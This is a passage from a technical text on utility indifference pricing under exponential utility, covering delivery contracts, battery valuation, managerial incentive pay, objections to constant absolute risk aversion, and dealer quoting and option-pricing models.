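The bank can gain more by choosing the date. If the price is below its average, the bank can buy the remaining shares, deliver, and collect the higher average. If the price is above its average, the bank does better to wait, because the average will move toward the price. So the delivery date depends on the price, and the right hedge depends on the delivery date. After 20 days, a bank that expects to deliver on day 60 should have bought a third of the shares, while one that expects to deliver on day 30 should have bought two thirds. When the price falls, the bank expects to deliver sooner and buys faster. If the price then recovers, the bank expects to deliver later and may sell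 some of the shares it has just bought.

The decision to deliver depends in turn on how many shares the bank still needs and what it would cost to buy them quickly. If the bank valued the choice of date as if it could buy instantly, and planned its purchases afterward, it would misprice the contract and plan the wrong purchases. It therefore solves for the price and the purchases together, working backward from the last date. On each permitted date, it compares the cost of finishing now with the certainty equivalent cost of continuing. The problem has five variables: the date, cash, the number of shares left to buy, the share price and its average. Exponential utility removes cash, and in the arithmetic price model only the gap between the price and its average matters, which leaves three variables.

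Guéant and colleagues use the stock from the option example and a contract for 20 million shares. The bank may deliver on any day from day 22 to day 63, and γ is 0.00000025 per euro. The indifference price is -€0.503 per share, so the bank would pay up to about €10 million to get the contract. In practice, banks offer the firm a discount on the average price. If the bank may only buy and never sell, the indifference price is -€0.486 per share, so the round trips in the unrestricted hedge add little value. In one simulated price path, the bank owned all 20 million shares by day 28 but waited until day 63 to deliver, to keep the right to choose the date.

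In the version that Guéant studies in the 2014 paper, the firm pays a fixed sum and receives as many shares as that sum buys at the average price. The bank's hedge is then never perfect, even for a known delivery date, because the number of shares that it owes changes with the average. For a sum of €900 million, which would buy 20 million shares at the starting price, the bank's gain is similar:

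| γ per euro | Bank's gain, fixed number of shares | Bank's gain, fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38% | 1.50% |
| 0.0000000025 | 1.35% | 1.49% |
| 0.00000025 | 1.12% | 1.19% |
| 0.0000025 | 0.42% | 0.47% |

The gains are given as percentages of the €900 million. These prices depend on γ much more than the discount on a block of shares does, because the main source of profit is a choice whose outcome is uncertain. At the highest γ in the table, the bank values the contract at less than a third of what a risk-neutral bank would.

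The two papers report opposite effects of volatility, probably because the second lists its results in reverse order. For a fixed number of shares, Guéant and colleagues find that the bank's gain rises from 0.56% to 1.12% and then 2.03% as the daily standard deviation goes from €0.30 to €0.60 and €1.20, because more volatility gives the bank more chances to deliver when the price is below its average. For a fixed sum, Guéant reports that the gain falls from 2.16% to 1.19% and then 0.61% over the same three standard deviations, and attributes the fall to the extra risk. This is hard to believe, because if the price never moved, it would always equal its average and choosing the date would be worth nothing. Even a risk-neutral bank gains only 1.50% when the standard deviation is €0.60, and halving the standard deviation should roughly halve that gain. In reverse order, the three figures for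 the fixed sum nearly match those for the fixed number of shares.

### Renting a battery

A battery owner can buy electricity when it's cheap and sell it when it's expensive. *Optimal Operation and Valuation of Electricity Storages in Intraday Markets* (Chancelier, De Lara and colleagues, 2025) works out the most a trader should pay to rent a battery for one day. The trader can't hedge the uncertainty about later prices, because no combination of traded contracts pays what a battery with limited capacity and speed can earn.

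The control is the amount of electricity to buy or sell in each of 24 hours. (The European market moved from hourly to 15-minute periods on September 30, 2025, which would make 96 decisions a day.) The trader waits until just before trading closes for each hour, so they know the current price but not the later ones. The battery's charge must stay between zero and its capacity, and in each hour it can charge or discharge only a fixed share of this capacity. Buying 1 megawatt-hour adds 0.95 megawatt-hours to the battery, and selling 1 takes out 1.05.

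The day-ahead auction sets a price for each hour of the next day. Chancelier and colleagues model the gap between this price and the price in the last hour of trading, using all 8,760 hours of French data for 2024. On average, 48% of one hour's gap carries over to the next, and the model adds a normally distributed shock. The carry-over explains only 23% of the variation, so most of the uncertainty about the gap remains until shortly before each hour. They chose the battery's losses and a spread of €1 on either side of the market price for illustration, not from data.

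A trader who doesn't rent the battery does nothing in this model, so their certainty equivalent is zero. The rent is therefore the certainty equivalent of the trading profit under the best trading plan, and the trader solves only one control problem. A trader who already owned a power station would have to solve two, one with the battery and one without, and take the difference between the two certainty equivalents.

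The capacity limits make this problem awkward to solve with the usual HJB methods, so Chancelier and colleagues use stochastic dual dynamic programming, which simulates price paths and approximates the value function with linear pieces. With eight possible price gaps per hour, a run takes about two and a half minutes on an ordinary computer, and finer approximations barely change the results.

The battery is worth more if it is larger, but for a very risk-averse trader the value levels off as capacity grows. A simplified example shows why. Suppose the trader can buy in the morning and sell in the evening, and the gain per megawatt-hour is normally distributed with a mean of €40 and a standard deviation of €30. With γ = 0.03 per euro, trading a megawatt-hours is worth

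40a - 13.5a²

euros. This is highest at 1.48 megawatt-hours, where it equals €29.60, and any capacity beyond that stays unused. With γ = 0.003, the trader would use up to 14.8 megawatt-hours and pay up to €296.

Faster charging also makes the battery more valuable, especially for traders with low risk aversion, who use the extra speed fully. Higher risk aversion lowers the value of every battery. Chancelier and colleagues also find that more volatile prices raise the value at every level of risk aversion they tried. The trader can profit from price swings and do nothing when prices are unfavourable, so the extra opportunities outweigh the extra risk.

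Chancelier and colleagues test their method with γ = 0.03 per euro, which corresponds to a risk tolerance of €33. This might suit a very small trader, but an energy company's γ would be thousands of times lower. If such a company rented a 1 megawatt-hour battery for a day, the charge for risk would be close to zero, and the battery would be worth about its expected profit. Risk aversion would matter for a very large battery or a long lease.

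### A manager's pay

A firm's profit depends on its manager's effort and on luck, but the owner sees only the profit. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked what pay contract the owner should offer.

Let cumulative profit follow dX = e dt + σ dW, where e is the manager's effort, measured by the profit it adds per year. Effort costs the manager ce²/2 a year in money terms. The manager has exponential utility and can change effort at any time in response to past profit. The owner is risk neutral and may make pay depend on the whole history of profit. The manager cannot hedge the random part of profit, and the owner wouldn't want them to, because a manager with no exposure to profit would have no reason to work.

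Suppose that at some moment an extra dollar of profit raises the certainty equivalent of the manager's pay by b dollars. The manager chooses e to maximise be - ce²/2, which gives e = b/c. To keep the manager from leaving, the owner has to cover the cost of effort, b²/(2c), and the manager's charge for risk, ½γσ²b². The owner's net gain per year is therefore

b/c - b²/(2c) - ½γσ²b².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/c - b/c - γσ²b = 0, and hence

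b = 1/(1 + γcσ²).

This share doesn't depend on the date, on past profit or on the manager's wealth. The owner therefore chooses the same b at every moment, and the manager's total pay is a fixed salary plus b times total profit. With most other utility functions, a good first year would make the manager richer and change the extra pay they require for bearing risk, so the best share would change too.

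A manager with a risk tolerance of $100,000 has a γ of 0.00001. If c is also 0.00001, a manager who received all of the profit would add $100,000 a year at a personal cost of $50,000. If profit has a standard deviation of $200,000 a year, γcσ² is 4 and the best share is 20%. The manager then adds only $20,000 a year. The effort costs them $2,000 and the risk another $8,000, so the net gain is $10,000, compared with $50,000 if there were no risk. The bonus from the added profit averages $4,000, so the salary has to be $6,000 above what the manager could earn elsewhere.

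The owner can offer stronger incentives when luck has less effect on the measure of performance. If an industry index accounts for 64% of the variance of profit, subtracting its effect before calculating the bonus leaves 36% of the variance and raises the best share to 41%.

Linear pay is not the best contract if the manager chooses effort only once. James Mirrlees showed in the 1970s that the owner can then do almost as well as if effort were visible, by paying a nearly fixed wage and threatening a severe penalty for extremely low profit. When luck is normally distributed, such a low profit is overwhelming evidence that the manager did not work. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, profit arrives in tiny steps, each of which reveals very little about effort, and the manager can adjust effort after each one. A contract with a penalty or bonus at some threshold would lead the manager to work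 hard when profit is near the threshold and slack off when it is far away. Linear pay gives the same incentive whatever profit has been so far.

The formula predicts that managers in riskier businesses receive a smaller share of the profit. In 2002, Canice Prendergast reviewed studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees and found little support for this. In several of the studies, incentives were stronger where risk was higher. One explanation is that owners in uncertain businesses don't know what the manager should be doing, so they leave the decisions to the manager and pay for results.

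## Objections to constant absolute risk aversion

In all of these contracts, a single number γ sets the charge for risk, regardless of how rich the bank, trader or manager is or how much is at stake. Arrow argued in 1965 that people's absolute risk aversion should fall as they grow richer, and most economists agree. For example, a coin flip for $1,000 would worry a student much more than a surgeon.

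### Wealth and the same gamble

In a survey, the Bank of Italy asked households how much they would pay for a security equally likely to earn them 10 million lire (about €5,000) or lose them the whole price. A household with exponential utility would give the same answer at any level of wealth. Using the answers, Guiso and Paiella (2008) found in *Risk Aversion, Wealth, and Background Risk* that absolute risk aversion falls as households' resources rise, and so rejected constant absolute risk aversion. They estimated that absolute risk aversion falls by about 0.7% for each 1% rise in consumption, less than the 1% that power utility implies.

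Household portfolios are evidence against constant absolute risk aversion. Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella (2011) followed Italian households over several years and found that the share of financial wealth they kept in risky assets hardly responded to changes in that wealth. An investor with exponential utility keeps a fixed number of euros in stocks, so a 10% rise in wealth should cut the share by about 9%. Power utility predicts a constant share, which is close to what they found.

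Comparisons between different people are harder to interpret. In *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, Cohen and Einav (2007) studied 105,800 new customers of an Israeli car insurer between 1994 and 1999. The average customer could pay $55 extra to lower the deductible by $182 per claim. On average, this saves money only for a driver who expects more than 0.3 claims a year. Customers averaged 0.245 claims a year, yet 18% took the offer. Some of them were cautious, and others knew they were likely to have an accident. Cohen and Einav used the claims drivers later made to separate the two motives.

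Owners of expensive cars and people with more education had higher absolute risk aversion. Of the estimates for three measures of income based on where customers lived, one was negative, one close to zero and one positive. Cohen and Einav warn that these results don't test whether people become less risk averse as they grow richer, which would require watching the same person at different levels of wealth. Cautious people may save more and study longer, and so end up richer.

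Studies that follow the same people over time mostly support Arrow's view that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth. *Risk Aversion and Wealth* uses the portfolios of investors on Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending site, and finds that they become more risk averse when falling house prices make them poorer. *A test of risk vulnerability in the wider population* uses a German share index as a proxy for the wealth of people in a panel survey. It finds strong evidence for Arrow's view with one of its two measures of risk attitude but not with the other.

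### Noisy choices

Estimates of γ also depend on how researchers treat mistakes. People often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, so researchers usually assume that a larger advantage in expected utility makes an option more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that this assumption works badly with exponential utility.

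Suppose two people have utility (1 - exp(-γx))/γ for an amount of money x, one with γ = 0.02 and the other with γ = 0.01. Each chooses between a sure amount and a coin flip with the same average. Each picks the sure amount with probability 1/(1 + exp(-D/10)), where D is its expected utility minus that of the coin flip.

| Choice | Takes the sure amount, γ = 0.02 | Takes the sure amount, γ = 0.01 |
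|---|---|---|
| $50, or a flip for $100 or nothing | 73% | 68% |
| $150, or a flip for $200 or $100 | 53% | 57% |

Adding $100 to every outcome multiplies D, the difference in expected utility between the options, by exp(-100γ), which is 0.14 for the more risk-averse person and 0.37 for the other. This factor would not change exact choices, but when choices are noisy, it makes the more risk-averse person more likely to gamble than the other.

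Sung and Wincelberg prove that such reversals occur for any two different values of γ, even if the two people make mistakes at different rates. Letting the noise vary continuously from one choice to another doesn't remove them, and neither does comparing certainty equivalents instead of expected utilities. The model can therefore rank two people's risk aversion one way when the prizes are small and the opposite way when they are larger. It also pushes a person's choices towards 50-50 as their wealth grows, which a researcher could easily mistake for falling risk aversion.

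Power utility has the same problem when every prize is multiplied by a large enough number, so the result is not a reason to switch to it. Sung and Wincelberg suggest a weighted sum of two exponential functions, with the two values of γ fixed in advance and only the weight estimated for each person. With this utility, absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, from near the higher γ towards the lower one. Cohen and Einav's main estimates avoid reversals because they assume that each driver chooses without error.

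### Resetting γ

Defenders of exponential utility usually reply that γ describes a firm at its present size. A trading desk with $10 million of capital and a relative risk aversion of 3 can set γ = 3/10,000,000, or 0.0000003 per dollar, and raise it to 0.000000375 if it loses $2 million. Gerber's rule, derived from the chance of ruin, works the same way, since doubling an insurer's reserves halves its γ.

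We can check how much this loses by comparing the desk with one that has power utility and the same relative risk aversion:

| Even chance of gaining or losing | Charge for risk, exponential utility | Charge for risk, power utility |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $567,000 | $586,000 |
| $5 million | $2.85 million | $3.29 million |

The two differ by about 3% even when a fifth of the capital is at stake, so the reply is strong for most contracts that a firm would consider.

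Acciaio and Penner's theorem on time consistency requires a constant γ, so a desk that resets its γ after a bad month may regret prices that it agreed earlier. This matters more when capital moves further during the life of a contract. It's probably a minor problem for a one-month option, but a desk will reset γ many times during a thirty-year guarantee to a pension fund.

### Small and large stakes

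Someone with γ = 0.001 per dollar turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because the average of exp(0.1) and exp(-0.11) is 1.0005, which is above the 1 they get by refusing. The same person turns down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, because the loss alone contributes exp(1)/2 = 1.36 to the average, which is already above 1. In general, a person with exponential utility turns down every even-odds bet with a possible loss of at least ln 2/γ, which is $693 here.

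In 2000 Matthew Rabin showed that the problem isn't limited to exponential utility. Suppose someone has a concave utility of wealth and would refuse the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth. Let a be the utility that losing their first $100 would take away.

- Refusing the bet means that gaining $110 adds at most a. Concavity then implies that each further $110 adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before. The total gain from any sum, however large, is at most a(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11a.
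- Losing a second $100 costs at least a. Each further $100 costs at least as much as the one before plus a tenth of the one before that, because refusing the bet at the lower level of wealth compares a $100 loss with a $110 gain. Ten steps cost at least 14a in total.

Since 14a is more than 11a, no prize makes up for an even chance of losing $1,000.

This result applies to exponential utility because of the condition "at every level of wealth". A person with logarithmic utility refuses the $100/$110 bet only if they have less than $1,100. Logarithmic utility therefore avoids the absurd conclusion, but it can't explain why someone with $50,000 in the bank might turn down the small bet.

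Laboratory choices show the same difficulty. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave people ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would pick the safe lottery four times. Holt and Laury then multiplied every prize by 20, 50 or 90 and paid in cash. The last column below gives the γ that produces the nearest whole number of safe choices.

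| Prizes multiplied by | Average number of safe choices | γ per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 0.015 to 0.026 |
| 50 | 6.8 | 0.010 to 0.016 |
| 90 | 7.2 | 0.006 to 0.009 |

People became more cautious as the prizes grew, but much less so than a fixed γ predicts. Someone with γ = 0.2, which fits the small prizes, would choose the safe lottery nine times when the prizes are 20 times larger, and would take $40 or $32 over a 99.9% chance of $77. Holt and Laury fitted a function that combines the exponential and power forms. Its absolute risk aversion falls and its relative risk aversion rises as the prizes grow. The function matches all four rows well, but Sung and Wincelberg show that it also produces reversals.

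Glenn Harrison and colleagues objected that the participants always saw the small prizes first. Holt and Laury's follow-up experiment (2005) gave each person only one size of prize. People made an average of 5.7 safe choices with the original prizes and 6.7 with prizes 20 times larger, so the effect doesn't come from the order.

One result from the 2002 experiment fits exponential utility. After playing for large prizes, people repeated the choices with small stakes. Of the 46 who had just won $77, 21 made as many safe choices as before, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. But $77 is a small change in wealth, and people may judge each lottery by itself.

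Cohen and Einav put their estimates of γ beside comparable ones, including Robert Gertner's and Andrew Metrick's from television game shows and Justin Sydnor's from home insurance. The last column here applies the formula ln 2/γ:

| Whose choices | γ per dollar | Loss refused at even odds, whatever the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli drivers, median | 0.000034 | $20,000 |
| Contestants on *Jeopardy!* (Metrick) | 0.000066 | $11,000 |
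| Contestants on *Card Sharks* (Gertner) | 0.00031 | $2,200 |
| Home insurance customers (Sydnor) | 0.0020 | $350 |
| Israeli drivers, mean | 0.0031 | $220 |
| Holt and Laury's subjects with the largest prizes, mean | 0.032 | $22 |

The means for the drivers and the laboratory subjects are high because a few very cautious people pull them up. Still, the game show contestants, who played for thousands of dollars, have much lower values of γ than the homeowners. This is consistent with γ falling as stakes rise, although people who volunteer for game shows may also enjoy risk.

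### Replies to Rabin

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied in 2001 that expected utility theory doesn't require utility to depend on total wealth. If people apply their utility function to the gains and losses from each gamble, we can't infer from a refusal today what they would do at other levels of wealth, and Rabin's proof no longer works. This answers Rabin's objection to expected utility in general, but not to exponential utility. With exponential utility, wealth cancels out of the decision, so a person with γ = 0.001 refuses the $1,000 bet whether utility depends on total wealth or on gains and losses.

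A better defence is that many people would accept the small bet. Refusing it takes a γ above 0.0009. The median driver in Cohen and Einav's data has a γ far below that, and would accept an even chance of gaining $100 or losing up to $99.66. People who do refuse the bet may have other reasons, such as a special dislike of losses, that a curved utility function describes badly. A dealer that wants a rule for pricing contracts need not copy them, and the $10 million desk would accept the small bet.

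The desk would still refuse any even-odds bet that could lose $2.3 million, or 23% of its capital, whatever the prize. With power utility and the same relative risk aversion, it would refuse any such bet that could lose 29%. So a γ chosen for the size of the firm gives reasonable answers for the stakes that the firm faces. The objection does undermine the idea that one γ, measured from small choices, could then price large contracts.

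### Calls with no finite price

The infinite price for an unhedged call on a lognormal stock follows from a short proof. Let K be the strike and S the stock price at expiry, where ln S is normal with mean m and variance s². The seller's loss is at least S - K. For any whole number n, exp(γS) is at least (γS)ⁿ/n!, which is one term of its power series. The formula for normal payoffs gives E[Sⁿ] = exp(nm + n²s²/2), and so

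E[exp(γ × loss)] ≥ exp(-γK) · γⁿ · exp(nm + n²s²/2)/n!.

This holds for every n. Since n! grows only about as fast as exp(n ln n), the n² term in the exponent eventually dominates, and the expectation is infinite for every γ > 0.

If the seller owns one share for each call, the share and the short call together are worth the smaller of S and K, which is never negative, so the price is finite. Holding 0.99 of a share isn't enough, because the seller still loses a cent for each dollar the stock rises above K, and the same proof applies to that loss.

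Exponential utility has a strange effect when trading isn't continuous. Between two trades, a lognormal price can reach any level, so a call seller who holds less than one share, even for a second, has an expected utility of minus infinity. For the one-year call in the earlier examples, with no drift and γ = 0.01, the best strategy is to buy a whole share at the start and keep it. The seller charges $8.53 whether they can trade twice a year or a million times, compared with $7.97 for continuous trading.

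Sohns, in *Utility indifference pricing in the Heston model*, proves a related result for the Heston model, in which the stock's volatility is random. A trader with exponential utility who can trade only at discrete times and holds a contract with a bounded payoff never sells the stock short. Sohns says that *A note on utility indifference pricing* (Gerer and Dorfleitner, 2016) had already hinted at this. Real traders do sell short, and Sohns concludes that market prices don't come from this method.

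The literal model does rule out short positions, but for a reason too remote to matter in practice. Someone who is short one $100 share overnight, with 20% yearly volatility and γ = 0.01, has an expected utility of minus infinity only because the share might be worth more than about $55 million by morning. Capping the price at any sensible level removes the problem and allows short positions again.

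Owning shares makes the price finite for any call on a stock that the seller can buy, including in models with random volatility. This doesn't work if the contract depends on something that nobody can trade. Trading a correlated stock then only replaces γ by γ(1 - ρ²) in the pricing formula. This is still positive at a correlation of 0.99, so the price of a call on a lognormal quantity is still infinite. A call on the volatility itself also has an infinite price if volatility is lognormal and the stock has no risk premium, because the stock can offset only part of the volatility's movements.

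Caps also work less well for contracts with realistic tails. The $8.92 that an unhedged seller asks for the capped one-year call depends on the stock price being lognormal. If there were also a one-in-a-million chance that a takeover battle drives the stock to $2,000, the option would cost the seller $1,900 in that case, and exp(19) is so large that the price would jump to $519. If the battle could only drive the stock to $1,000, the price would be $9.66. The price depends mostly on a guess about an event that has probably never happened. A desk with a γ of 0.0000003 doesn't have this problem with one call, but it does with several hundred thousand of them.

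### Possible replacements

Power utility avoids the objection about wealth, but it makes the problem with calls worse, because the seller must be able to cover the payoff in every outcome. *Log-optimality with small liability stream* assumes that an investor with logarithmic utility can do this. Even then, explicit solutions are rare, and the paper approximates the investor's value by a series in the size of the liability, up to the fourth power.

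Expected shortfall, which bank regulators compute over the worst 2.5% of cases, is finite for a call on a lognormal stock. Suppose a firm accepts a deal if the average gain is more than 6% of the expected shortfall. The firm refuses the $100/$110 bet, since the average gain is $5 and the expected shortfall is $100. It accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 if the gain is more than $1,120, so Rabin's problem disappears. But the rule treats a bet the same as one a thousand times larger, so the firm gets no extra compensation for concentrating its risk. The rule is also time-inconsistent, as in the earlier example with two coins.

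In 2000, John Cochrane and Jesús Saá-Requejo proposed ruling out prices that would give someone too good a deal, measured by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average gain divided by its standard deviation. In the three-outcome market, the best hedge for the call struck at $100 leaves a standard deviation of $7.07. If no deal may have a Sharpe ratio above 0.1, the price must lie within $0.71 of $10, a much narrower range than ruling out arbitrage alone gives. Traders already think in Sharpe ratios, so they can discuss this limit more easily than γ. However, the method gives a range instead of a single price, and the range per call doesn't depend on how many calls are traded.

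Here is what these two rules imply for the seller of the unhedged one-year call:

| Rule | Seller's lowest price | With a one-in-a-million chance of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, γ = 0.01, payoff capped at $10,000 | $8.92 | $519 |
| Average gain of at least 6% of expected shortfall | $10.73 | $10.74 |
| Sharpe ratio of at least 0.5 | $14.54 | $14.61 |

The last two rules give stable prices because they put very little weight on the rare event. This may be an improvement if the seller could survive the event, but a firm that would go bankrupt if the stock reached $2,000 ought to charge more than an extra cent for that risk.

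Forward utilities keep the exponential form but change how it moves through time. Anthropelos (2011), in *Forward Exponential Performances*, points out that ordinary utility maximisation fixes a final date in advance, and offers no way to value a contract that ends after it. Marek Musiela and Thaleia Zariphopoulou instead proposed choosing today's utility function and letting it evolve forward, as

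U_t(x) = -exp(-γ_t x + A_t),

so that an investor who trades as well as possible keeps the same expected utility from date to date, and anyone else loses some.

The simplest case has a constant γ and no interest. Let λ be the stock's average return divided by its volatility σ, which may change at random, and let A_t grow at λ²/2 per year. For an investor who holds a dollars of stock, the average of exp(-γX + A) then grows at the rate

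½(γaσ - λ)².

This is never negative, and it is zero only when a = λ/(γσ), the Merton holding. So the investor holds the same amount of stock whether they plan to stop in one year or ten, which removes the conflict between horizons that Berton and colleagues studied.

γ can also change over time, but only in a particular way. Gordan Žitković proved that the risk tolerance 1/γ_t must equal the value of some portfolio that starts at 1/γ₀. Anthropelos shows that the investor's strategy then depends on initial wealth, since each extra dollar goes into γ₀ units of that portfolio. This gives a consistent version of the reply about resetting γ. A desk may let its risk tolerance rise and fall with the stock market. If it loses capital on a risk that it couldn't hedge, no portfolio matches the loss, and resetting γ afterwards breaks the consistency.

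Forward utilities don't help with calls, because at each date the utility is still exponential in wealth. The user also has to choose a process for γ, when most firms already find it hard to choose a single value.

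## How far the two prices differ, and what market prices show

The dispute over γ matters less if the indifference price is close to the risk-neutral price. The gap between them depends on the size of the trade and how much of the risk the seller can hedge. Researchers have mostly used stock index options to study whether dealers charge for the risk they can't hedge.

### Small trades

Mania and Schweizer rewrite the seller's price so that it uses only the minimal entropy measure Q^E, the pricing measure closest to the actual probabilities:

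p = (1/γ) ln min E^{Q^E}[exp(γ(B - G))].

B is the payoff, G is the gain from trading, and the minimum is over trading strategies. For small γ, the cumulant series turns this into the mean of B - G plus γ/2 times its variance. Trading gains average zero under Q^E, so the choice of strategy affects only the variance. If the best hedge leaves a variance of ε², then

p ≈ E^{Q^E}[B] + (γ/2)ε².

For n contracts, the charge per contract is γnε²/2. Kallsen and Rheinländer prove in *Asymptotic utility-based pricing and hedging for exponential utility* that, to first order, both the price and the hedge come from this problem of minimising variance under Q^E.

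In the three-outcome market with equal probabilities, the best hedge for the call struck at $100 leaves a variance of 50. For a dealer with γ = 0.01, the formula gives $10.25 for one call, which matches the exact price to the cent. For ten calls it gives $12.50 each, while the exact price is $12.00. For a hundred calls it gives $35 each, although $15 each covers the seller in every outcome.

The choice of pricing measure can matter more than the charge for risk. In the earlier case with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the expected payoff under Q^E was $8.79, and a dealer with γ = 0.01 adds 27 cents for one call, for a price of $9.06. A second dealer, who calibrates to a market quote of $10, values the call at 94 cents more. They disagree because the first dealer relies on an estimate of the actual probabilities and the second relies on the quote. Risk aversion narrows the gap, which would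 otherwise be $1.21. The first dealer would sell at $10, but only about two calls, because the charge for the next one would exceed $1.21.

### When the hedge is almost perfect

A better hedge reduces the charge for a given number of contracts, but it also lets the seller take a larger position. Suppose clients will pay $10,100 for as many copies of the gas contract as the supplier wants to sell. The futures have no risk premium, so the complete-market price is $10,000. Selling n copies earns 100n on average and leaves a variance of n²ε², which is worth

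100n - (γ/2)n²ε².

The best number is n = 100/(γε²). With γ = 0.0005, it grows quickly as the correlation between the futures and the bill rises:

| Correlation | Lowest fee for a single contract | Copies sold at $10,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $10,020 | 2.5 |
| 0.999 | $10,002 | 25 |
| 0.9999 | $10,000.20 | 250 |

In every row, the average charge for risk is $50 per copy, so the gap between the two prices doesn't shrink as the market approaches completeness. Anthropelos, Robertson and Spiliopoulos (2018), in *The Pricing of Contingent Claims and Optimal Positions in Asymptotically Complete Markets*, prove more generally that the product of position size, risk aversion and hedging error stays roughly constant, as long as the market price stays away from the complete-market price. With proportional trading costs λ, this product is γnλ², so halving the costs allows a position four times as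 large.

The result requires a buyer willing to pay $10,100 when the contract is almost replicable. Anthropelos and colleagues show that the equilibrium price tends to the complete-market price if everyone's initial exposure is small compared with these positions. The two prices can remain different if one investor starts with a very large exposure. For example, suppose a client with the same γ as the supplier owes fifty copies of the bill and the correlation is 0.999. The two split the risk evenly, and the price of one more copy is 10,000 + 25γε², or $10,100.

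Anthropelos and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the size of the market for privately negotiated derivatives, which they put at more than $700 trillion in face value. They don't test this, and face value greatly overstates the risk because many contracts offset each other. The argument does weaken a common defence of risk-neutral valuation, that small hedging errors lead to small pricing errors. This is true for a small trade, but a dealer with small hedging errors has a reason to make large trades, on which the pricing errors may not be small.

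### What a dealer should quote

A market maker is a dealer who continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, work out the quotes of a market maker with exponential utility who holds q shares. The share price s follows dS = σ dW, and the dealer values the shares at the market price at time T. With cash x and no further trading, the certainty equivalent is

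x + qs - (γ/2)q²σ²(T - t).

One more share changes this by s - (2q + 1)γσ²(T - t)/2, which is the most the dealer would pay for it. Giving up a share lowers it by s - (2q - 1)γσ²(T - t)/2, which is the least the dealer would accept. The average of the two is the reservation price:

r = s - qγσ²(T - t).

In their simulations, s = 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1 and T = 1. A dealer who starts with five shares has a reservation price of 98, and so quotes low prices to attract buyers. A dealer who starts short five shares has a reservation price of 102.

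The dealer then decides how far from these limits to quote. Avellaneda and Stoikov assume that orders arrive at a rate proportional to exp(-kδ), where δ is the distance between the quote and the market price. If the dealer sells at m above their own limit, each sale multiplies the utility score by exp(-γm), so the best m maximises

exp(-km) · (1 - exp(-γm)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives m = (1/γ) ln(1 + γ/k), which is 0.645 on each side when k = 1.5. The two limits are 0.40 apart at the start, so the dealer's selling price is 1.69 above the buying price. These quotes rely on a first-order approximation of the effect of future orders. A risk-neutral dealer would still quote a spread of 2/k, or 1.33, because wider quotes earn more on each trade. A wide spread is therefore weak evidence of risk aversion. A shift in quotes after the dealer buys or sells is better evidence, because a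 risk-neutral dealer in this model never shifts them.

Avellaneda and Stoikov compared these quotes with equally wide ones that always centre on the market price. Over 1,000 simulations, the centred quotes earned more on average, but their profits varied more.

In a second standard model, by Álvaro Cartea and Sebastian Jaimungal, the dealer maximises expected profit minus a penalty of φq² per unit of time for holding q shares. With exponential utility, the corresponding penalty is γσ²q²/2, so the two models agree if φ = γσ²/2. *Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026) proposes using this relation to test real trading desks. A researcher would estimate γ from a desk's spreads and φ from how it handles inventory, then check whether γ equals 2φ/σ². The estimate from spreads may be poor, because most of the spread barely depends on γ. If the two values differed widely,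 the desk would not be using a single γ.

### Price impact in options

The reservation price treats holding shares as the only source of risk. Someone who sells options can hedge with the stock, but pays for each adjustment. Ekren and Nadtochiy (2019), in *Utility-based pricing and hedging of contingent claims in Almgren-Chriss model*, study a dealer with exponential utility who faces these costs. The dealer's indifference price depends on how many options they already hold, so a client who buys options raises the price of the next one, even if the client knows nothing about the stock. For small trading costs, they express this price impact in terms of the cost of trading the stock, which is easier to measure.

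A rough calculation for N calls shows where the impact comes from. By the earlier formula for a block of shares, closing a gap of z shares between the dealer's holding and the ideal hedge costs az², where

a = √(ηγσ²/(2V)).

Whenever the ideal hedge moves, it opens a new gap, which adds a times the square of the move on average. The average total of these squares is the variance of the hedge at expiry. The hedge ends at N shares if the calls pay out, which has probability p, and at zero otherwise. So the cost is about

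aN²p(1 - p).

With the quadratic trading cost from the liquidation example, this gives €3.0 million for Guéant and Pu's call on 20 million shares. Their numerical solution, with a slightly different trading cost, was €3.2 million. The next call costs 2aNp(1 - p) more than the frictionless price, so each million calls that clients buy raises the price by about 1.5 cents. Since a contains √η, a stock that is four times as costly to trade should have twice the price impact in its options. This can be tested, because price impact in both stocks and options can be estimated from trading data.

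Dolinsky and Moshe (2021), in *Utility Indifference Pricing with High Risk Aversion and Small Linear Price Impact*, let trading costs go to zero while γ or the position grows fast enough to keep aN constant. For a dealer who starts with no shares, the price of a call then approaches the price, without trading costs, of a call whose strike is lower by aN. In Guéant and Pu's example, this limit lowers the strike by €0.60 and gives a price of €2.21. Guéant and Pu computed €2.18, and the price without trading costs is €1.90.

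A dealer can also reduce the risk by changing quotes instead of trading stock. In *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact* (2025), a simulated dealer starts short 100 options on a stock that is expensive to trade. It learns to hedge only part of the exposure and to reduce the rest gradually by setting its quotes to buy back options.

### Customer demand and option prices

If dealers could replicate options perfectly, they would supply any number at the same price. Garleanu, Pedersen and Poteshman (2009), in *Demand-Based Option Pricing*, model risk-averse dealers who can't. In their model, customer demand for an option raises its price in proportion to the variance of the part that dealers can't hedge. It also raises the price of another option in proportion to the covariance between the two options' unhedgeable parts. In the three-outcome market with equal probabilities,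 a dealer with γ = 0.01 who has sold one call asks $10.49 per unit for a little more of it, up from $10. The price of the put struck at $90 also rises, from $6.67 to $6.99.

To test the model, they used records from 1996 to 2001 that separate dealers' positions from their customers'. They found that demand helps explain why index options were expensive overall, and why some strikes were more expensive than others. Among options on single stocks, those in greater demand were also more expensive.

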